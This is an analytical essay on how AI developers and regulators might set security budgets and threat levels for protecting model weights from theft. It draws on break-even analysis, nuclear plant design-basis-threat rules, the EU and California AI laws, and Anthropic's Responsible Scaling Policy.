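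The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews important federal regulations, recommends the method in the 2003 version of Circular A-4, its guidance to government agencies. An agency that cannot put a figure on an important benefit should work out the smallest benefit that would justify the regulation's cost. OMB replaced the 2003 version with *Circular No. A-4, Regulatory Analysis* in 2023 but rescinded the replacement in January 2025, as Cordes (2026) notes in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. The 2003 version then came back into force.

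Suppose a developer is considering a security programme that costs $2 billion a year, to guard against a catastrophe that would cost the world $10 trillion. The programme is worth its price if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 5,000 (the cost divided by the loss), for example from 2 in 5,000 to 1 in 5,000.

Nobody could measure such a small change. Over 5,000 years, an analyst would expect two catastrophes without the programme and one with it, and luck could easily produce the same difference. The calculation still shows what people would have to believe to support the programme:

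| Yearly chance of catastrophe without the programme | Share of that risk the programme must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Not worth $2 billion even if it removes all of it |
| 1 in 5,000 | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% |

If a board agrees that the programme would remove half the risk, it only has to decide whether the yearly chance is above 1 in 2,500. A director who puts it at 1 in 100 and one who puts it at 1 in 1,000 can both vote for the programme without settling their disagreement. Under the Gordon–Loeb model, the same disagreement would substantially change the best budget.

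The programme is easier still to justify when the board counts the developer's own losses. In the invented Gordon–Loeb example, the weights had a 20% chance of being stolen each year, and a theft would cost the company $10 billion. If the $2 billion programme halved that chance, it would save the company an average of $1 billion a year. The benefit to outsiders would justify the other $1 billion if at least one theft in 1,000 led to the catastrophe. The board has no data on how often that would happen either, but it can at least ask biologists and security experts what would have to happen between the theft and the disaster.

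#### Where the method stops working

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) explains that break-even analysis works only if the uncertainty has some limits. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should go ahead even if it knows nothing more. Likewise, if experts agreed that the developer's programme would cut the yearly chance by between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100, the programme would be worth its cost, because even the smallest cut in that range is above the break-even point of 1 in 5,000. If they could say only that the cut was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, the break-even point would fall inside their range and the method would give no answer.

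At the extreme, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot give any of them a probability. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who described it in 1921. Sunstein thinks that its pure form is rare, but that regulators may face something like it with a new technology.

The break-even result also depends on the size of the catastrophe. If the worst case is the death of all 8 billion people, and each life is valued at $10 million, the programme has to reduce the annual probability of that catastrophe by only one in 40 million to break even. Hardly anyone could be confident that a serious security programme does less than that, so nearly every proposal would pass. Break-even analysis therefore still has the problem of fat tails and unbounded losses.

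A programme can also pass a cost-benefit test as a whole while wasting most of its budget. Suppose the first $500 million lowers the yearly chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 2,500, which is worth $4 billion, and the remaining $1.5 billion lowers it by only another 1 in 50,000, which is worth $200 million. The whole programme is worth more than twice its cost, but the developer should spend only the first $500 million. Conversely, Mueller and Stewart note that some counter-terrorism measures may be worthwhile even though the total spending they audited is not, so each needs its own test.

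A programme can pass the test and still not be the best use of the money. At $10 million a life, a $10 trillion catastrophe is equivalent to a million deaths, so cutting its annual probability by 1 in 5,000 prevents the equivalent of 200 deaths a year on average. Mueller and Stewart cite a group of experts who estimated that $2 billion spent on immunisation and nutrition could save more than 1.5 million lives. That seems very optimistic, but even a hundredth of it would be 15,000 lives. This comparison applies to a government that pays for security, as Gekker and colleagues propose, but not to a developer choosing between security and more chips.

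### Probability neglect

Mueller and Stewart blame much of the spending on probability neglect. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that when a danger arouses strong emotions, people concentrate on how bad it would be and think too little about how likely it is. Someone who pays $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900 may just be very cautious, but if they would pay the same when the chance is 1 in 100,000, they are hardly considering the odds. In experiments where researchers vividly described the cancer that arsenic in drinking water can cause, people offered about as much to remove a small risk of it as to remove one ten times larger.

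Officials can build the same mistake into a procedure. The Department of Homeland Security often gave a potential target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the scores. A target with no chance of being attacked could therefore score 80 and rank above one that scored 55 for vulnerability and consequences and 20 for likelihood. Multiplying the two scores would have given the first target zero and ranked it last.

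A board would make a similar mistake if it chose SL5 only because the strongest states could defeat SL4, without considering how likely those states are to attack.

Probability neglect can also lead to underspending. Sunstein notes that people sometimes treat a real risk as if it did not exist, and that they judge risks partly by how easily they remember examples. Many more people buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, but fewer do as memories fade. Nobody remembers a disaster caused by stolen model weights, so a developer's directors may be more likely to ignore the danger than to exaggerate it.

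### A limited rule for catastrophes

Sunstein is more sympathetic to precaution than Mueller and Stewart are. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he says the high cost of counter-terrorism is worth bearing, on reasonable assumptions, even if the probability of harm is fairly low. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) argues for taking precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. One reason is that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Another is that politicians tend to delay when a precaution costs money now and its benefits come much later. A third is that a regulator may have no reliable probabilities to work with.

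The strictest version of planning for the worst is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule gives absurd results if it is followed everywhere. In one of Sunstein's examples, a new technology could bring benefits of $2 billion a year or a loss of $10 million, and nobody knows the probabilities. Maximin would require banning the technology to avoid a loss that is tiny for a country.

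Sunstein therefore argues that the rule makes most sense when one option has a far worse worst case than the other, the possible gains from the two are not hugely different, and following the rule does not cost too much. A developer can apply these conditions without knowing the chance of a catastrophe. Keeping weights off laptops plainly meets them, because it costs little and removes an easy route for a thief. The isolation that RAND requires at SL5 is a harder case, because it could delay or restrict the use of valuable models.

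#### Precautions that create risks

Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong precautionary rule would forbid every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. Longer queues at American airport security, for example, led some travellers to drive short distances instead of flying, and a study cited by Mueller and Stewart estimated that this caused at least 500 extra road deaths a year. Over a similar period, Muslim extremists killed about 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones.

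Strict protection of model weights could also have dangerous side effects. If isolation slows a careful developer, a less careful rival may take the lead. Isolation could delay the use of a new model to find and fix software flaws before criminals exploit them. The break-even calculation should include these risks. If the $2 billion programme raised the yearly chance of some other $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, it would have to lower the chance of catastrophe from theft by 3 in 10,000, instead of 2, to break even.

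Developers know little about either number, so an appeal to caution is not by itself a reason for stricter security. Sunstein accepts that the hardest cases require judgement because no simple rule can settle them. He still thinks strong protection against a possible catastrophe is reasonable where waiting for more information would be unwise, even at the risk of taking too many precautions.

### How far terrorism resembles the theft of weights

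Mueller and Stewart used break-even analysis to calculate how many attacks would justify the spending, but they needed historical data to argue that the real number was much lower, and they had several decades of it. They cite a study that found an average of 420 deaths a year from international terrorism between 1968 and 2006. They put an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack at about 1 in 3.5 million. No similar record exists for dangerous models, so a developer that calculates a break-even point of 1 in 5,000 has nothing to compare it with.

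Even the record of past terrorism is little help in estimating the chance of the very worst attacks. A list of attacks that ended in August 2001 would have contained nothing on the scale of September 11. The lack of nuclear attacks is also weak evidence that they are unlikely. If the yearly chance were 1 in 30, the break-even point for the largest explosion in the table, there would still be a better than one-in-three chance of going 30 years without one. For catastrophes of that size, counter-terrorism planners have little more evidence to go on than AI developers do.

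Mueller and Stewart answer that people often mistake an extreme event for the start of a trend. They expect anyone who predicts far more destructive attacks to explain why terrorists would suddenly become so much more capable. An AI developer can offer part of such an explanation, since models are improving rapidly in AISI's hacking tests. That is a good reason to expect theft to become easier, but it doesn't show how often a theft would lead to a catastrophe.

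#### Attacks that defences prevent

Attacks might be rare because the defences work. In response to this objection, Mueller and Stewart calculate how many deaths the defences would have to be preventing for terrorism to be an unacceptable risk without them. By one common standard, a risk starts to become unacceptable when it kills one person in 100,000 each year. In the United States, the defences would therefore have to be preventing more than 3,000 deaths a year, roughly the toll of the 11 September attacks. Mueller and Stewart argue that the plots exposed since 2001 would have killed far fewer people, even if all of them had succeeded.

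This is a strong reply for terrorism, because the police arrest plotters and courts examine their plans. AI developers have much less evidence. A security team can count the attempts it blocks, but it cannot see when a foreign state decides an operation would be too difficult. Even if no theft has gone unnoticed, the team cannot tell whether its defences deter thieves or few thieves have tried, and those two explanations would justify very different budgets.

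#### Strong attackers and catastrophic harm

Mueller and Stewart also accuse officials of exaggerating the enemy. They cite an estimate that al-Qaeda's central organisation had fewer than 150 members. This criticism is harder to make about the theft of weights, because several states have large intelligence services.

A state that steals a model probably wants to use it for its own economy, army or spies, and would have little reason to start an epidemic. A catastrophe would usually also require a further event, such as a second theft by a terrorist group, a leak or a serious accident. Strong attackers therefore increase the chance of theft more than the chance of catastrophe. A developer that treated every theft by a state as a $10 trillion loss would neglect probability in the way Sunstein describes.

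Mueller and Stewart's advice on nuclear terrorism also applies to model weights. If the main reason for a security budget is the danger of an engineered epidemic, a government should compare protecting the weights with other ways of preventing one, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA or preparing vaccines. Those measures could also help against someone who used an openly published model, or no model at all.

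## Nuclear plants and AI laws: who names the attacker to be resisted

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American nuclear power plants, decides which attackers their owners must guard against. A successful attack on a reactor, like the misuse of a stolen model, is unlikely but could do enormous harm to people who have no say in the security budget. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have begun to regulate the security of AI models, but they mostly let developers decide which attackers to resist.

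### The attacker that every plant must defeat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls its chosen attacker the design basis threat. Engineers use "design basis" for the conditions a structure must withstand, such as an earthquake of a certain strength. The threat has been part of the regulations since 1979, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, and each plant must be able to defeat it "with high assurance". The owner writes a security plan suited to the site, which the NRC reviews and approves.

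The public description is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, better known as 10 CFR 73.1. It covers:

- dedicated attackers with military skills, who are willing to kill or die and know which equipment to attack
- one group or several, coming through one entry point or several
- help from insiders, who may pass on information, disable alarms or join in the violence
- automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents
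- vehicles on land or water, including vehicle bombs
- a cyber attack

RAND's tiers rank attackers by people, time and money. The NRC instead describes attackers' tactics and equipment, which plant operators can more easily use to decide what walls, guards and procedures they need.

The regulation describes one threat for sabotage and another for the theft of weapons-usable nuclear material. Power plants have to resist only sabotage, because used fuel is too large, hot and radioactive to attract thieves. The theft threat applies to fuel facilities that handle enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium to be worth stealing. Guarding weights is more like guarding that material than guarding a power plant, except that a stock check can reveal stolen plutonium but not stolen weights, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place.

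The regulation's public text omits how many attackers a plant must expect and how large their bomb might be. Those details are in documents that only people with clearance can read. The NRC can update the details without rewriting the regulation, as long as they stay within its scope.

#### How the NRC picks the numbers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat*, which explains the current rule, describes how the agency chose the size of the attacking force. Its staff analysed hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including the few very large ones. They compared the results with known attacks on guarded sites and with terrorists' own training manuals. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies then commented.

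The data still needed interpretation. Several members of the public argued that plants should be ready for at least 19 attackers, the number who took part in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NRC replied that one government report had counted four separate hijackings, while the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. The number of attackers per attack was therefore four or five by the report's count and 19 by the FBI's.

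The NRC considers tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for. It does not plan for the worst case because, it argues, there is no limit to the attacks people can imagine. This approach is a practical answer to security vendors who exaggerate threats to sell more protection. RAND similarly listed a method of stealing weights only if it had a real case or the support of several experts.

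This approach suits attackers who change slowly, but an AI agent can gain a new skill with the next model release, before any criminal has used or trained for it. An AI regulator who copied the NRC's method would therefore also need regular tests of what the newest models can do, such as those AISI runs.

### How the threat grew after 2001

In April 2003, 19 months after the September 11 attacks, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for a stronger attacker. Owners hired more guards, added patrols and barriers, checked vehicles farther from the buildings and screened employees more thoroughly. In 2005 Congress told the agency to revise the regulation and to consider 12 factors, including large coordinated teams, suicide attacks and help from several employees. The revised regulation, published in the Federal Register in March 2007 as *Design Basis Threat*, added boats, boat bombs and cyber attacks.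 It also removed wording that limited attackers to four-wheel-drive vehicles and help from one insider.

About 820 of the 919 public comments called instead for barriers such as "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables that would stop an airliner before it reached the reactor. The NRC refused, arguing that actively stopping an aircraft takes military weapons and is the job of the armed forces and the agencies responsible for airports and airlines.

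The NRC did require plants to prepare for the damage. Since 2002, owners have had to plan how to keep the reactor and used fuel cool after a fire or explosion destroys a large part of the site. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014), regulations published in 2009 also required procedures for responding to specific aircraft threats. The NRC's engineering studies of a few plants found that a crash was unlikely to both damage the core and release radiation that could affect public health. They also found that staff would still have time to act if there were a release.

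AI developers have no equivalent of that second line of defence. Operators can cool a damaged reactor, but nobody can do much about a copied model on a foreign state's computers. Leaving defence against a strong attacker to someone else is therefore a more serious decision for model weights than it was for aircraft attacks on nuclear plants.

#### Mock attacks

The NRC tests the plants' defences with staged attacks called force-on-force exercises. Since 2005 the law has required one at each plant at least every three years. Mock attackers, using weapons that fire lasers instead of bullets, try to reach the equipment that keeps the reactor safe. They can concentrate their force or split up, depending on where the plant's strategy looks weakest. Guards know weeks in advance roughly when the exercise will take place, so the results measure their best performance more than their usual performance.

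A regulator could test an AI developer's defenses against software attacks far more often. AI agents are now cheap enough that an inspector could use them to attack a copy of the developer's network every week, without warning. Testing defenses against bribery and break-ins would still take human testers, and even they could hardly imitate a foreign intelligence service that spends years recruiting an employee.

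### What cost is allowed to decide

In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule on when it could demand improvements at existing plants, and the rule allowed it to weigh their cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaigning group, sued. In Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington read the Atomic Energy Act as setting two standards. The NRC must ensure "adequate protection" of the public, whatever that costs the owners. It may also demand more than adequate protection, and may consider cost when deciding whether to do so. The court struck down the 1985 rule because its wording did not clearly separate the two standards.

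The NRC's revised rule separates measures needed for adequate protection from improvements that go beyond it. Those improvements have to make plants substantially safer, and the gain has to justify the cost.

Suppose a regulator decided that adequate protection for a dangerous model meant SL3. A developer at SL2 would then have to reach SL3, whether that cost $50 million a year or $500 million, and the regulator would not have to put a price on a catastrophe. To also require the $2 billion programme from the break-even example, the regulator would have to show that the benefit was worth the cost.

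Deciding what counts as adequate is difficult. The court accepted that adequate protection need not mean zero risk, but left the level to the NRC. For security, the NRC chose the largest attacker "against which the Commission believes private security forces can reasonably be expected to defend". Some members of the public objected that "reasonably" was a way to take cost into account. The NRC denied this, and said it had relied on threat assessments, its own experience and the legal limits on guards' weapons. It added that cost could play a part in the detailed guidance on how plants comply, some of which is secret.

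Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, had already raised a similar concern in 2006. They reported that NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft description of the threat after the industry objected, and warned that the agency appeared to be considering what the industry thought feasible instead of what terrorists might do. A ban on considering cost seems hard to follow in practice, because few people can judge what is reasonable for a company without knowing roughly what it would cost.

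#### The British rule on gross disproportion

British safety law openly allows employers to consider cost but gives more weight to safety. Employers must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". In Edwards v. National Coal Board, a 1949 case about a miner killed by a fall of rock, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it required was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

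Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, gives figures for this. They come from the regulator's evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the 1980s:

| Who faces the risk | How many times the benefit the cost may reach |
|---|---|
| Workers | Up to 3 |
| The public, when the risk is low | 2 |
| The public, when the risk is high | 10 |

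These figures are starting points, and no formula links a level of risk to a factor. The figures are also for safety, while Britain has its own design basis threat for nuclear security, so the two methods can be used together.

Under a factor of 10, the $2 billion programme would be compulsory if it lowered the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by at least 1 in 50,000, instead of 1 in 5,000. In the invented Gordon–Loeb example, the best yearly budget for society was $532 million if one theft in 1,000 led to a catastrophe. A developer that kept spending until the last dollar bought only ten cents of expected benefit would spend $1.9 billion, cutting the remaining chance of theft from 3.2% to 1%.

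Applying the factor still requires a probability. If experts can say only that the programme lowers the chance by between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, both break-even points fall inside that range. The outcome then depends on who has to prove the case. An American regulator who wants more than adequate protection must justify the cost, and could not do so with such vague evidence, so the company could avoid paying for the programme. In a British prosecution, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, which would be equally hard, so a British company could have to pay for it.

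### Enemies of the United States

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), or 10 CFR 50.13, is a separate rule that excuses an applicant for a plant licence from building defences specifically against "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The rule dates from a time when people feared that Cuba might attack plants in Florida. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts* (2007) extended the exemption to newer kinds of licence.

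The exemption is narrower than it sounds because the design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, regardless of who sent them. If a foreign government hired a team whose rifles and truck bomb were within the limits of that threat, the plant would still have to defeat the team. The NRC also declined to define exactly where the owner's duty ends and the government's begins. It expects guards who face a stronger force to keep resisting as well as they can while local police and federal forces come to help. If private guards could use better weapons, the NRC might raise the design basis threat to match.

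The owner therefore pays for defences against attacks that private guards can handle, and the government deals with anything larger. This is sensible for reactors because guards cannot legally own anti-aircraft missiles and the military can take over. A foreign state that openly attacked a reactor would also risk war.

#### How much of this applies to AI developers

States are the most capable thieves of model weights, and they routinely spy on one another's companies. Espionage rarely leads to war, and the victim may never learn who was responsible or even that anything happened. A developer free to ignore foreign governments could therefore ignore the thieves with the greatest means and some of the strongest motives.

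The government also could not step in as it would at a reactor. An armed attack on a plant is obvious, and guards can hold out until help arrives. Someone who copies weights over a network may have finished before the developer calls for help, and the government cannot then recover every copy.

The legal argument for limiting the threat is also weaker for AI developers. The NRC limited the threat that nuclear plants must resist partly because the law reserves the heaviest weapons for the military. No such law prevents a developer from isolating its network, capping the speed at which data can leave or buying specialised chips. But the law does generally stop a company from breaking into an intruder's computers, and a company cannot see secret intelligence about planned operations or check its employees against classified records.

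For weights, it may therefore be better to divide responsibility by type of defence than by type of attacker. The developer would build the barriers, even those meant to stop states, and the government would supply what only it has. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, proposes that the US government share intelligence with developers and give them more access to its staff vetting and red teams.

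The nuclear rule may still hold for the strongest operations. If some of RAND's experts are right that no defence could seriously hinder an OC5 attacker, it would be unreasonable to require a company to defeat one. The government would then have to deter the attacker. It could also decide that some models are too dangerous to build until someone can protect them.

### What AI laws require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the American nuclear standard in its wording. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the equipment it runs on. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026.

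The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way for developers to comply with the law. A company may decline to sign it, as Meta did, but must then show by other means that it complies. Signatories must write down a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend their defences to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. It must also reflect what the developer's models can do now and may soon be able to do.

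States are not on that list by name, though a leading developer could hardly deny expecting them, given the public warnings. The code also does not specify how strong an attacker developers should plan for. A lone hacker with $1,000 and a gang of ten with $1 million are both outsiders who do not work for a state. One developer could plan for the first and another for the second, and the Commission would have to argue about whether each goal was adequate.

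The code is more specific about defences. It lists measures such as encrypting the weights, keeping a register of the devices that store them and checking the backgrounds of people with access. A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment does not apply to models less capable than a model anyone can already download, which makes sense because weights lose their value quickly.

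California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights against modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". That phrase includes every possible thief but does not specify how capable any of them is.

The developer must then follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In effect, California enforces whatever the developer chooses to promise, including promises in the voluntary safety policies that several companies had already published. This gives developers an incentive to promise less, because a company that promises SL4 and reaches only SL3 risks a fine, while one that promises SL2 and delivers it complies.

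SB 53 will also add little to the sparse public record of thefts. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury.

In September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a legally non-binding accord on what the president now calls "super intelligence". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes its main commitments, under which each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor and appoint a board committee to oversee all three.

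The accord deals with dangerous abilities and models that break into other people's systems. None of the quoted commitments mentions anyone who might steal a model. Auditors are to assess whether a company's controls work "as intended", so a company that intended only to stop amateurs could pass. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signatories accept that it may later make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord to reporters as only "a start".

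| Text | Attackers named | Who decides how strong they are | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear regulation | Armed teams with inside help, vehicle bombers, cyber attackers | The NRC | Set by the NRC, which can also suspend a licence |
| EU code of practice | Outsiders not working for a state, insiders, others the developer expects | The developer, with review by the Commission | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
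| California's SB 53 | "Internal or external parties" | The developer | $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | None | Nobody | None |

The fines differ enough to affect a security budget. At Anthropic's rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. That is more than the company in the invented Gordon–Loeb example would spend to protect its own profits. A fine of $1 million is 1% of the first $100 million in that example.

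### What happened in other industries

Mitch and colleagues compared American security rules for chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, government contractors, cloud services, health records and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They found that the federal agencies and industry groups behind these rules had acted because they believed market forces alone would not produce enough security. Their reasons included that companies have too little incentive to prevent harm to outsiders and that weak links could endanger a whole industry.

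This finding is about what regulators believed, and the choice of cases favours it. Regulators would probably never have imposed such rules on an industry whose companies protected themselves well enough, so that industry would not have appeared in the comparison.

Cases in which companies checked themselves are better evidence. The American defence department at first let contractors certify their own compliance with its cybersecurity requirements. Audits in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor authentication, which RAND includes in SL1. The health department found widespread failures when it began to audit hospitals and insurers instead of relying on their self-assessments. Standards in the electricity industry were voluntary until Congress made them enforceable in 2005, two years after a vast blackout. AI developers have more money and expertise than a small clinic, but these cases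 are a good reason to verify the claims in their frameworks.

Mitch and colleagues sketch four approaches for AI and rate what each would achieve:

| Approach | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High |
| Security conditions for selling to the government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Low |
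| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low |

Only the first includes explicit goals for protection against states. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, because there was too little public data to determine which existing regime had produced the best security. The researchers link the choice of regulator to how dangerous one thinks AI could become, so a board or government that disagrees about the risk will also disagree about that choice.

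#### Checklists

A common complaint about security rules, made by some experts in the RAND study, is that detailed requirements encourage companies to tick boxes and assume they are safe. Such requirements also don't suit every site. A rule that demands a fence, for example, makes little sense for a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building on an open campus.

Naming an attacker avoids much of this, because the company has to show that its whole system would stop that attacker. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now wants to go further in that direction. In June 2026 it proposed replacing what it called "decades-old prescriptive requirements" with rules based on performance and on "credible risks" (*NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping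 Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that the change would let owners dramatically weaken their defences and is meant to save them money.

A flexible rule lets a company choose the cheapest effective defence, but it also lets the company do too little. Mitch and colleagues conclude that flexible standards need a regulator who reviews each plan, which takes more skill and staff than checking a list of requirements. Few regulators have enough of either. The office that investigates breaches of health records, for example, cut its investigative staff by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose substantially.

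#### Slow rules

The final design basis threat came five and a half years after the attacks that prompted it. The NRC spent longer on security measures for a national store of nuclear waste, which it proposed in December 2007 and abandoned in February 2026, as Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026) reports. An independent review found that cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants had gone more than ten years without an update, and the law behind that programme lapsed in 2023.

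AI developers cannot wait that long. Models' hacking abilities improved so quickly during 2026 that a law listing the defences needed in April would have been out of date before most legislatures could amend it.

The NRC's two-part structure offers a partial solution. A law could require developers to stop an attacker of a certain strength and let an agency revise the details as models improve. The NRC also used direct orders in 2003 to strengthen the attacker that plants had to resist, four years before it updated the regulation. The drawback is that the agency has discretion over a description it keeps secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has changed that description in response to new evidence or to lobbying.

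#### Regulators cannot price the harm either

A regulator has no better data than a developer on how often a stolen model would lead to an epidemic, but it has a reason to count harm to outsiders, which a company's own calculation leaves out. It can also make every developer meet the same standard, so that a company racing others does not fall behind by paying for strong security. This helps less against foreign competitors, who may not face the same rules.

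Specifying the attacker that defences must resist also avoids putting a price on the catastrophe, but someone must then judge what level of protection is adequate. That judgement can change with the government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements*, follows a presidential order to reform the agency.

Requirements above the adequate level are even more vulnerable to repeal, because they have to pass a cost test. One American rule required designers of new reactors to show that, if an airliner hit the plant, either the core would stay cooled or its containment would stay intact. The NRC did not quantify the benefits when it introduced the rule. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* reports that the agency now wants to let the rule expire, having concluded that the gain in safety for future reactors would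 not justify the cost. An AI regulator that required SL4 as an extra precaution, without estimating its benefits, could expect a later government to ask whether they justified the cost.

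## Anthropic's security standard: tying protection to what a model can do

European and Californian law largely leave AI developers to choose which attackers they will resist. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, bases that choice on how much harm a model could do, and requires stronger protection for models that could do more. The company therefore has to test what a model can do, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely a theft is or what an epidemic would cost.

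### How a threshold sets the level

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. The threshold that has mattered most so far concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such a weapon. Other thresholds concern AI research, because a model that can do researchers' work could speed up the development of even stronger models.

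Anthropic matches the thresholds to AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, a name it adapted from the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level has a deployment standard, which limits what users can get out of the model, and a security standard, which protects the weights from theft. ASL-3 is a different standard from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

The stronger standard applies when a model reaches a threshold, and also when Anthropic has not yet shown that the model is far enough below it. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025, although it had not determined whether the model needed it. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, because the developer pays for protection until it knows how dangerous its model is. If it relied on a cost-benefit calculation, it could not set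 a budget until someone supplied a probability.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force at the time, also covered models that needed ASL-3 defences before those defences were ready. Anthropic could use a quicker substitute that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on a small isolated network. If no substitute worked, it would delete the weights. Such a rule gives a company a reason to fund the defences, since it must otherwise give up the model.

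### From conditions to goals

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the policy's versions. The main changes that affect security are:

| Version | In force from | Security requirement or change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | For ASL-3, attackers who do not work for a state should be unlikely to steal the weights, and states should need to spend heavily to do so |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A list of attackers in and out of scope replaces the general wording |
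| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for models that help state weapons programmes; the AI research threshold splits in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with published safety goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

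The 2023 version of ASL-3 required some protection against every state. From 2024, the standard no longer covered states that target Anthropic specifically. The newer wording is easier to check but requires less protection.

Anthropic expected to add the missing protection at higher thresholds. In the October 2024 text, reproduced in the policy database AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, it expected to need security against theft by states once a model could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In March 2025 Anthropic split these abilities into two thresholds, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and another, with stronger safeguards, for dramatically speeding up AI research.

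Version 3.0 changed the method. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with its safety goals, and Risk Reports that assess the danger from all its deployed models. Anthropic also separates what it thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do alone. The company publicly grades itself against the roadmap's goals, but it doesn't have to meet them before it can continue. One early goal was to start "moonshot" research projects on unusually strong information security. Anthropic recorded in April 2026 that it had started them, and replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

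In a post about the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) argued that the higher safeguards in its earlier policy might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The change matters a lot for a security budget. A dangerous enough model would previously have forced the company to build defences against states or stop, whereas now the company explains how far it has got and why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the same structure.

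### The attackers that ASL-3 covers

Version 2.2 divided the possible thieves as follows:

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with new attack methods |
| Terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, which can build new attacks from zero-days |
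| Corporate espionage teams | Employees who can get access to systems that process the weights |
| Other employees | Employees whom a state has recruited or coerced |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | |

Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state that wants biological weapons can hire biologists, so a model that can only bring a novice up to the level of a student adds little. On this reasoning, a developer should consider how much more harm a thief could do with the model, and it can save money by not defending against attackers who would gain nothing dangerous.

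The reasoning fails if the state passes the model on or loses it to terrorists. It also depends on which ability is the concern. A state gains little from basic help with biology but could gain a lot from a model that finds zero-days, and Anthropic has since built such models.

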